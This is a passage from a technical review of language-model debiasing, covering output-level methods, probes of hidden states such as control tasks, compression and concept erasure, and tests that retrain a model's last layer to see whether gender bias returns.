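The hidden states may still contain the association, because the network can make the he/she gap zero in every context by giving both words the same readout row. It would then be unable to prefer "he" even after "The man said that". Qian and colleagues left it to future work to develop a version of the method that spares justified uses of gender.

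They did look at the word embeddings, where occupations ended up almost exactly as far from male words as from female ones. But this would also happen if the vectors for "he" and "she" had merged. "Nurse" could still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", and they did not test for such clusters.

A second test measured how unevenly neutral words appeared near male and female words in text the model wrote. This score fell from 0.531 to 0.218. The remainder may be largely chance rather than surviving bias, because the score averages absolute log-ratios, which random variation can only raise. A word equally likely to appear near male and female words would score about 0.22 on average if it appeared near them 54 times.

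### Equalizing whole predictions

HEIMAT, a recent method from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, compares contexts instead of word pairs. It first prompts a model to reveal its associations, for example by asking for the gender of a long-haul truck driver. From the answers it builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. It then fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions for every prompt in a set, by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

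$$L_{\text{JSD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,\bar p\big), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j$$

This loss lets a model assign a probability near 1 to "nurse" for someone who works in a hospital, as long as the probability is the same for women and men. A confidence penalty, by contrast, favors flat probabilities.

Lan and colleagues mainly tested the models' outputs. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two similar sentences, with 50% as the ideal. HEIMAT moved BERT's gender score from 58.0% to 50.0% and its race score from 58.1% to 47.5%. Llama 2's gender score fell from 60.3% to 54.1% and its race score from 67.6% to 55.6%. BERT's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks barely changed.

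A model can score the ideal 50% without making neutral predictions if it strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half. The training had uneven effects on biases it did not target. BERT's religion score fell from 71.4% to 43.8%, past the ideal, and its age score worsened from 55.2% to 63.2%. A French model's disability score worsened from 62.1% to 77.3%.

Lan and colleagues tested internal vectors only with SEAT, which measures whether sentences about one group lie closer to certain attributes than sentences about another. BERT's average effect size, where zero means no difference, fell from 0.621 to 0.183 for gender and from 0.716 to 0.237 for race. This is evidence that HEIMAT changes the representations as well as the output probabilities. However, SEAT compares average similarities, and an association can survive in directions that hardly affect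 those averages. In van der Wal and colleagues' LSTM, for example, much of the information about male words lay outside the main gender direction. Lan and colleagues did not train a probe to look for such remnants or retrain the model to see whether the bias returned.

In principle, matching whole distributions constrains the hidden states much more than equalizing the probabilities of "he" and "she". BERT's readout turns 768 numbers into about 30,000 logits, so two inputs to the readout that produce identical probabilities must generally be identical. In practice, the match is only approximate, and the divergence gives little weight to differences in the probabilities of very unlikely words, so traces of gender could remain there. Even a perfect match at the last layer would not require the earlier layers to lose the association.

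### Entropy inside the network

Attention weights also sum to one, so they have an entropy too. It is low when a token draws its information from only a few others. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, used this to train hate-speech detectors, which tend to react to the names of groups. A detector may flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree" because of the words "Muslim" and "woman". Their method, EAR, rewards high attention entropy in every layer:

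$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $H^{\ell}$ is the average attention entropy of the tokens in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regularization. EAR acts directly on the process that builds the hidden states, so it is not an output-level method. It does not need a list of groups to protect.

Attanasio and colleagues measured how well BERT separated hateful from harmless comments that mention a particular group, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. EAR raised the score from 71.0 to 80.1 on an English dataset about misogyny and from 69.4 to 74.3 on one covering many groups. On an Italian dataset, the score went from 47.3 to 48.6, so the detector was no better than chance on this test with or without EAR. These scores come from the detectors' predictions, so they do not measure whether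 the hidden states still link "Muslim" with hate. *Weigh Your Own Words* (2023) adapted EAR to models that write replies to hate speech, aiming to make the replies more specific.

Increasing attention entropy does not always make a model fairer. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect sexist or toxic comments on three datasets. They measured fairness by how much the rate of flagged comments changed when they swapped the gender words. EAR made the models less fair on average in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, though four of these five changes were small. The largest drop in fairness was 3.3%, for BERT on Twitter posts, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

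Zayed and colleagues then applied a temperature to the attention weights of already trained models and chose the value that gave the best fairness without much loss of accuracy. In four of the six cases the best setting spread attention more widely, but for RoBERTa on two of the datasets it concentrated attention on fewer words. They suggest that spreading attention helps when a model attends too heavily to a stereotyped word, but does harm when it increases attention to a stereotyped word the model had mostly ignored.

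The two studies measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A detector can become better at separating hateful from harmless comments about women and still flag comments about women more often than the same comments about men.

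## Probing hidden states for bias that no longer shows in outputs

A model's hidden states may still link nurses with women even when its output probabilities are balanced. Researchers check for such links by testing whether probes, which are small classifiers, can recover them from the hidden states. An influential early demonstration used word embeddings, an older technology that stores one fixed vector per word.

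### Word vectors that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two sets of word vectors that other researchers had debiased. Both methods measured a word's bias by its projection on the gender direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Hard-Debiased edited existing vectors so that gender-neutral words had no component in this direction. GN-GloVe trained new vectors and pushed gender information into a single coordinate, which users could drop.

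The table compares each debiased set with ordinary vectors. In the first two tests, chance is 50%.

| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary vectors | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbors, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

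In the first test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured in the original vectors, and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups without gender labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. In the third, they counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbors and compared the count with the profession's original bias.

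The bias survived because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens résumés could use these similarities to favor men even if the résumés contained no gendered words.

Some of the clustering may reflect topics rather than stereotypes. The most biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the other, and an algorithm could separate these words into clothing, childcare and sport. The test on professions is less open to this objection, and the correlation there remained high.

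Both methods directly targeted gender in the vectors, yet left much of it behind. There is little reason to expect output-level methods to remove more, since they change hidden states only indirectly, if at all.

### How a probe works and why its accuracy can mislead

To probe a language model, a researcher runs sentences through it and saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and word. Each hidden state gets a label, such as whether the occupation in the sentence is stereotypically female. A linear probe then learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ to predict the label, while the language model stays frozen:

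$$P(\text{female-typed}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen. If the probe is meant to detect a stereotype, these sentences must not contain words like "she", because the probe could then succeed just by recovering the pronoun.

Even then, a probe may be accurate either because the model groups occupations by gender or because the probe has memorized a label for each occupation. Suppose the training and test sentences mention the same 40 occupations. The hidden states identify the occupation, so a flexible probe can learn which label goes with each one and score well even if the model does not group occupations by gender.

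*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorizing labels. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the task only by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

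When probing ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

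Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to hold the most information. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

A control task for occupations would assign each one a gender by coin flip. Testing only on occupations absent from the training data guards against memorization even more directly, because memorized labels don't help with new occupations. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier passed a test of this kind, in which it had to label words it hadn't been trained on.

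*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label in every context, so memorization is the best strategy. The objection is weaker for occupational stereotypes, which also attach one label to each word.

Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them for probes of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning works when inserted elsewhere. Hidden states from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among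 hidden states from the same position. A study of bias could shuffle labels among sentences that share a template, in case the template gives away the label.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

Probes can be equally accurate on two models even if the information is much easier to find in one model's hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The easier the labels are to predict from the hidden states, the fewer bits it takes.

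Without any learning, $n$ labels with $K$ possible values take $n\log_2 K$ bits. This is the uniform code. The online code sends the labels in blocks. The first block, of $t_1$ labels, uses the uniform code. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to encode the next block, and repeat until they have sent everything:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1\mid \text{their hidden states})$$

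Here $S$ is the number of blocks and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ of them. Compression is the uniform code length divided by the online code length:

$$C = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, half about male-typed occupations and half about female-typed ones. The uniform code needs 1,000 bits. The table shows two models and gives in brackets the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label.

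| Labels sent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 32 bits (80%) | 74 bits (60%) |
| 201–400 | 30 bits (90%) | 64 bits (80%) |
| 401–1,000 | 44 bits (95%) | 44 bits (95%) |
| Total | 207 bits | 282 bits |
| Compression | 4.8 | 3.5 |

The two probes end up performing equally well, but the one for model A reaches that performance with fewer examples, which means the stereotype is easier to extract from model A.

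Voita and Titov used ELMo's lowest layer to show the advantage of measuring code length instead of accuracy. Their probe was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer held no grammatical information. But the online code for the random labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones.

Compression is easy to interpret only when the labels are balanced. If 90% of the labels were "male-typed", a probe could reach a compression of about 2.1 just by learning that proportion, without using the hidden states.

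### Debiasing that made a shortcut easier to extract

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used compression to test whether debiasing removes dataset bias from hidden states. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, FEVER and SNLI, another natural language inference dataset, and trained each version with five random seeds.

They compared ordinary training with three debiasing objectives, each of which relies on a weak model that captures the shortcut:

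- Debiased focal loss multiplies an example's loss by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. Examples that the shortcut solves then count for less.
- Product of experts multiplies the two models' predictions during training, so the main model learns mostly what the weak one misses.
- Confidence regularization trains the model on softer targets where the shortcut works.

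Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to predict from BERT's summary vector for a sentence pair whether the shortcut was present. The overlap probe, for example, predicted whether every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first. They balanced the labels, so chance accuracy was 50%.

The table gives the results for overlap on MNLI, with standard deviations across seeds. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the last two methods, it shows one of several versions.

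| BERT version | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 ± 0.0 | 59.7 ± 2.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 ± 0.0 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 88.8 ± 1.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 1.6 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 91.7 ± 0.7 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 93.0 ± 1.0 | 74.0 ± 5.8 |

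Every debiased model did better on HANS, and the overlap was easier to extract from every one. For confidence regularization, the increase in compression is more reliable than the gain on HANS. Compression rose by 1.4, about six times the standard error of the difference, while the HANS score rose by 14.3 points, only about 1.4 times its standard error, because results varied so much across seeds.

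Confidence regularization did not have this effect on every dataset. On SNLI, it lowered the compression of overlap from 4.6 to 4.2, although HANS accuracy rose from 48.4% to 62.0%. Overlap was still far easier to extract than from the pretrained model, where its compression was 2.2. On FEVER, where the probe looked for negation words, compression (2.97 to 3.03) and challenge-set accuracy (56.0% to 56.2%) hardly changed.

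Mendelson and Belinkov also found that, in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models with larger gains on challenge data tended to have higher compression. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant alone. In a better test, they varied only the strength of one method. As they raised $\gamma$ in the debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 on MNLI, the overlap and subsequence shortcuts became steadily easier to extract.

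Probes for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, showed only slight differences between the debiased models and ordinarily fine-tuned ones, generally within the variation between seeds, so the debiased models did not simply encode everything better.

One possible explanation, at least for confidence regularization, is that a model must detect the shortcut to match its softened targets. Another is that detecting word overlap helps a model attend to word order, because sentences with the same words in a different order can differ in meaning. Mendelson and Belinkov suggest that extractable bias may be useful for generalization, but they did not test why it increased.

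Their probes detected whether two sentences share their words, not whether the model links that overlap to an answer. Overlap is a fact about the text, and a good model may well represent it. The higher compression shows that BERT encoded overlap more clearly, while the better HANS results suggest that it relied less on overlap to answer "entailment". The experiment therefore shows that predictions can become less biased without the model losing information about the bias, but not that the biased association itself grew stronger.

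Mendelson and Belinkov caution that their results concern dataset bias, not social bias. Orgad and colleagues' later results for gender were mixed.

### What a failed probe is worth

When a probe finds no bias, the model may be unbiased, or the probe may have too little data to detect its bias. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how to tell these cases apart. They probed BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for gender, race, religion and age bias.

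The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random text from one group a higher score than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On matched pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for every model and every trait. When only 30% of the texts had a marker, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The reported AUC was 0.55 in an audit of a hundred sentences with even fewer markers.

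Simple arithmetic explains most of the drop. Suppose a probe recognizes every marker perfectly. It can rank two texts correctly if at least one has a marker, but must guess if neither does. If a share $\alpha$ of texts has markers, then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, this gives 0.755, so even a perfect probe would look mediocre. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it gives 0.549. More complex probes cannot exceed this limit, and in Hai and Li's tests they usually did worse than linear ones.

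With 100 test texts, half from each group, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.058. A probe with no information would score 0.55 or higher about one time in five, so a score of 0.55 shows neither that a model encodes gender nor that it doesn't. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

Their formula gives the number of test texts an auditor needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a perfectly encoded marker, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, that number is about 32 if 30% of the texts have markers and about 870 if 5% do. Cross-validation, which reuses the same texts for training and testing in turn, roughly doubles these numbers. Real probes need even more texts because the formula assumes the best possible probe.

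When researchers probe a model before and after debiasing, a fall in AUC from 0.70 to 0.55 is evidence that debiasing removed the bias only if both tests used comparable texts and enough of them.

Most of Hai and Li's experiments concern explicit markers, which any competent model should encode. One comes closer to testing stereotypes by applying a probe trained on gender-marked sentences to 160 gender-neutral sentences about professions. The probe's scores matched occupational stereotypes with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models, and the newest, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had the highest.

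The 160 sentences covered only 16 professions, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sentences suggests. If we count each profession once, 0.69 is within the range of chance, but 0.87 probably is not. Probes trained directly on the stereotype labels scored 1.000, but that result is less convincing. The cross-validation seems to have allowed the same profession in both training and test sentences, so a probe could have memorized the 16 labels.

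### Erasing information to see whether the model uses it

A model's hidden states may encode information that doesn't affect its output. The readout layer may not use the direction that encodes the information, or the model may use it only in earlier layers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property. They erased the property from the hidden states and measured how the predictions changed.

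They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how erasing four properties from BERT's last layer affected its accuracy in predicting words, which was about 94% beforehand.

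| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing it | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT's hidden states, but BERT's predictions depended heavily on the former and hardly at all on the latter. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property changed the predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a probe can find information that the predictions hardly depend on.

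In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were larger than those from erasing random directions. Information that seems unused in one setting can therefore have a small effect in another.

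Erasing the link between occupations and gender from a model's hidden states could show whether an output-level method has left the model with a stereotype it encodes but doesn't use. If the model's pronoun probabilities stay the same, the link wasn't affecting them for the prompts tested. It could still affect other prompts, or start affecting outputs again after retraining.

Repeated removal is a blunt tool. It took out 36 directions to erase the starts of phrases, a property with only two values, and may have removed unrelated information too. *LEACE* (2023) offers a more exact method, based on a theorem. Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. LEACE equalizes the averages with the smallest possible change to the hidden states:

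$$r(h) = h - W^{+}PW\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the method removes at most one direction of the rescaled space. Erasing a concept at one layer affects only the computation after that point, so *LEACE* also describes "concept scrubbing", which applies the method at every layer in turn.

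Making the averages of two groups equal doesn't remove all the information that distinguishes them. For example, if half the female-typed occupations had the value −1 and half had +1, while all the male-typed ones had 0, both averages would be 0, but a probe that squared the value could separate the groups perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that erasing a concept overall differs from erasing it within each category of the task. Suppose three-quarters of the women in a dataset are nurses and the rest are surgeons, with the reverse for men. Along one direction in the hidden states, male nurses are at 0, female nurses at 1, male surgeons at 2 and female surgeons at 3. The average is 1.5 for both women and men, so LEACE would change nothing. But among nurses alone, or surgeons alone, position along this direction predicts gender perfectly. A debiased model could therefore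 pass a linear test for gender across all biographies and still treat male and female surgeons differently.

### Which layers hold stereotypes

A probe at one layer can miss information at another. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT, using a set of texts in which 30% had markers. The last layer never gave the best result, and the first or second layer did in five of eight cases. This makes sense for markers such as "woman", which are words in the text. Label smoothing and similar methods probably affect the later layers most, so probing only the last layer could make them look more effective than they are.

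Stereotypes may be easiest to find deeper in the network. In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers, for associations involving nine traits, including religion, age and race. For each trait, they wrote 1,000 prompts such as "The violence was carried out by a". They recorded the output of each layer's feed-forward network at the last word and the probabilities the model gave to different social groups as the next word. Then they trained a small network for each layer to predict those probabilities from the layer's recorded output.

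The F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) generally rose with depth, though they often dipped in the last two layers. For physical appearance, the nine best layers were all between layers 19 and 30 and averaged 0.92. For race, which had more groups and less balanced data, the average over all layers was 0.39.

This pattern may come partly from the study's design, because the probes predicted the model's own next-word probabilities, which are easier to predict close to the output. The results therefore don't rule out that the associations form much earlier, as Trinley and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B suggest.

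Xiao and colleagues also showed that the model used the information the probes had detected. While the model answered questions, they adjusted the activations in nine layers until the probes predicted equal probabilities for all groups. They tested this on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, where a bias score of 0 is neutral. On questions without enough information to answer, the age score fell from 11.9% to 0.1%, while random changes to the activations left it at 11.9%. The religion score went from 9.7% to −1.3%, while random changes brought it to 9.1%. The adjustment also made the model less accurate on BBQ, partly because it sometimes rejected a correct answer that fit a stereotype.

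On BiasAsker, whose questions call for direct comparisons between groups, the unmodified model gave biased answers only 0.38% of the time on average across disability, gender, physical appearance, race and religion, and 7% of the time for age. Its responses were often refusals stating that it had no personal opinions. For religion, the rate was 0.3%, even though the same model had a clear religious bias on BBQ, which Xiao and colleagues reduced by changing its activations.

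## Retraining the last layer to see whether bias returns

A probe can show that a debiased model's hidden states still encode gender, but not that the model would use that information to make biased decisions. A more direct test is to train a new last layer for the model and see whether the biased decisions return. The test is also realistic, because developers often keep an existing model's hidden layers and train a new last layer for their own task.

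### How the test works

1. Debias a model and measure the bias in its outputs.
2. Freeze every layer below the readout, so that the hidden states for a given text cannot change.
3. Discard the readout and train a new one on the original, skewed data.
4. Measure the bias again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a model that had the same training but no debiasing.

The last step shows how much bias to expect if debiasing left the hidden states as they were. Let $B_{\text{deb}}$ be the bias after debiasing, $B_{\text{re}}$ the bias after retraining, and $B_{\text{ref}}$ the bias of the retrained model that never went through debiasing. The share of the bias that returned is then

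$$R = \frac{B_{\text{re}} - B_{\text{deb}}}{B_{\text{ref}} - B_{\text{deb}}}$$

If $R$ is 0, the new readout is no more biased than the old one. If $R$ is 1, the debiased hidden states support as much bias as those of the untreated model.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

Orgad and colleagues ran this test on RoBERTa, using a dataset of almost 400,000 biographies. The model had to predict each person's occupation. They fine-tuned it on the original data and on three debiased versions:

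- Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men.
- Oversampling repeats biographies of the less common gender until the numbers match.
- Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

They fine-tuned ten models on each version, with different random seeds, then trained ten new readouts for each model on the original data. The test set had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation.

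Their main measure is the correlation between the percentage of women in an occupation and the true-positive gap, which is the share of women in that occupation whom the model classifies correctly minus the share of men. A high correlation means that the model recognizes women best in female-dominated occupations and men best in male-dominated ones. Another measure, the sufficiency gap, compares the actual occupations of women and men to whom the model assigns the same occupation.

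The table also gives compression, which is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation before retraining | After | Sufficiency gap before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

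Subsampling looked by far the best method before retraining. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 with no loss of accuracy, but retraining the last layer brought it back to 0.70. By either measure in the table, $R$ is 84%. The correlation doesn't reflect how large the gaps are, so their total size is a useful check. That total fell from 2.39 to 1.60 and rose to 2.16 after retraining, which gives a lower $R$ of 64%.

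Scrubbing hardly reduced the correlation, but it halved the sufficiency gap, and only 6% of that improvement disappeared after retraining. After oversampling, gender was twice as easy to extract from the model's hidden states as from those of the untreated model, and the retrained readouts were more biased. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training repeatedly on the same few biographies encourages a model to learn the link between gender and occupation.

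### Coreference, and how well compression predicted the return

The other task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues measured bias in this task as the difference in score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences. The debiasing method called anonymization removes names from the training data, while counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training examples with male entities replaced by female ones.

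| Training data | Compression | Score difference before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Anonymized | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Counterfactual augmentation changed the hidden states much more durably than subsampling did. $R$ is 36% when used alone and 12% in combination with anonymization.

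Compression accounted for 71% of the variation in bias after retraining across the coreference models. But it did not rank the two best methods correctly, since more bias returned with the method that had slightly lower compression.

For occupations, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the correlation measure before retraining and 30% afterwards. For the sufficiency gap, the figure rose from 20% to 57%. Compression was therefore more closely related to the bias a model could regain than to the bias it currently showed. The pattern was weaker in DeBERTa, a related model, where the figures after retraining were 12% and 25%. For one measure, the total gap in false positives, the share fell instead, from 35% to 5%.

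The difference between the tasks may come from what each probe had to predict. In coreference, the probe had to predict the stereotypical gender of an occupation with the pronouns hidden, and it was tested on occupations absent from its training data. In the biographies, the probe only had to predict the person's gender, which the text often states. A RoBERTa with random weights, which cannot have learned any stereotype, scored 5.61 on the biography probe, higher than the fine-tuned model's 4.12.

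Scrubbing's low compression may also be partly due to the text, since scrubbed biographies contain fewer clues to gender. A probe identified gender from them 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the originals. It still beat chance because some clues remained, such as "midwife" for women and "emergency" for men among nurses.

### When only the readout changes

Orgad and colleagues also trained readouts on a RoBERTa model they had not fine-tuned, so any change in bias had to come from the readout.

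With the original data, the correlation was 0.84 and the sufficiency gap was 12.0. Subsampling the data reduced them to 0.16 and 1.5 and raised accuracy slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Training a single linear layer improved these results at least as much as fine-tuning the whole network on the same data. Retraining that layer on the original data would rebuild the biased classifier, so $R$ is 100% by construction.

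Scrubbing did not reduce bias when only the last layer was retrained. The correlation stayed at 0.81 and the sufficiency gap rose to 13.8. Scrubbing worked only when training could also change the hidden layers, whereas subsampling reduced bias without changing them.

### What carries over to output-level methods

All of these methods change the training data, so their figures do not apply directly to temperature scaling, label smoothing or confidence penalties. The readout-only case does apply to them, because it shows that measured bias can fall a lot without any change in the hidden states.

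With temperature scaling, all of the bias is certain to return in this test, because step 3 discards the temperature along with the readout.

Retraining the last layer would be an informative test for label smoothing and confidence penalties, because both can change the hidden layers. No published study appears to have run this test. Researchers would need to train the new last layer with the ordinary loss, since a smoothed loss would flatten the outputs again and hide any bias that returned. Some language models use one matrix for both the last layer and the input embeddings, so researchers would have to copy the matrix and keep the input copy frozen.

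The subsampling result gives some reason to doubt that smoothing removes bias. Balanced data remove the statistical link between gender and occupation, so using gender no longer improves the network's predictions, yet a last layer retrained on its hidden states still showed 84% of the original bias. Uniform smoothing at the usual strength keeps 90% of that link in the training targets. But smoothing also pulls hidden states into tighter clusters, which might discard some gender information that subsampling keeps.

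### Does retraining teach the bias anew?

The data in step 3 are skewed. In the occupation data, for instance, only 15% of software engineers are women. The new readout might therefore learn the bias from these data instead of uncovering bias already in the model. Orgad and colleagues attribute the return of bias in all their models to the skewed data.

Comparing the methods answers part of the objection. Every new readout was trained on the same biographies, but the sufficiency gaps ranged from 5.2 to 10.9. If the data alone determined the gaps, they would have been about equal, so the hidden states must have made a difference.

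The subsampled model may have kept an association between nursing and women, or it may have kept only each person's gender, from which a retrained last layer could learn that women in the data are more often nurses. In the second case, the model could be free of the stereotype and still show an $R$ of 84%.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a meaningless code, A or B, to each biography and fine-tuning the model so that the code is as easy to extract as gender but unrelated to occupation. They would then retrain the readout on data where the code is as unevenly spread across occupations as gender is. Any bias involving the code would have to come from the retraining. If its correlation also reached about 0.70, retraining would be enough to explain the return of gender bias. If it reached only 0.40, the hidden states had probably kept some of the old association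 between gender and occupation.

For models that predict pronouns, a simpler control would be to retrain the readout on sentences about half of the occupations and test it on the rest. If a readout trained only on sentences about nurses and engineers predicts "she" for receptionists, the hidden states must already place receptionists closer to nurses than to engineers.

The distinction may matter little to someone who adopts a debiased model, because most real data are skewed too and the bias would return either way.

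### New classifiers on debiased large language models

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) ran a close equivalent of the test on newer models. Its debiasing method, FACU, trains the model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and penalizes the squared difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers. Other terms in the loss make the stereotyped answer less likely and its opposite more likely, and keep the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original. FACU is therefore an output-level method, although it updates all the model's weights.

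They then froze each model, fed it descriptions of people from the Adult dataset, and trained a logistic regression on the hidden states to predict who earned more than $50,000. The table compares two measures, both of which are ideally zero. The first is the average difference between the two answers' probabilities after they are rescaled to sum to one. The second is the gap in the classifier's error rates between women and men, known as equalized odds.

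| Model | Answer gap, original | With FACU | Error-rate gap, original | With FACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.312 | 0.291 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 0.291 | 0.288 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 0.292 | 0.287 |

FACU removed about 90% of Llama's answer gap but only 7% of its error-rate gap, and the other two models' error rates hardly changed. Across three datasets and three fairness measures, however, 24 of the 27 comparisons improved, and one of Gemma's gaps fell by almost half, from 0.199 to 0.104. Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that debiasing a model makes later decisions fairer.

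Most of the bias on Adult probably came from the retraining data, so the small effect there does not prove that FACU merely masked the stereotype. A logistic regression trained directly on that data, without any language model, had an even larger error-rate gap, 0.365. The descriptions also state each person's sex, so even an unbiased language model could pass that information to the classifier.

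### From the base model to prompts and instruction tuning

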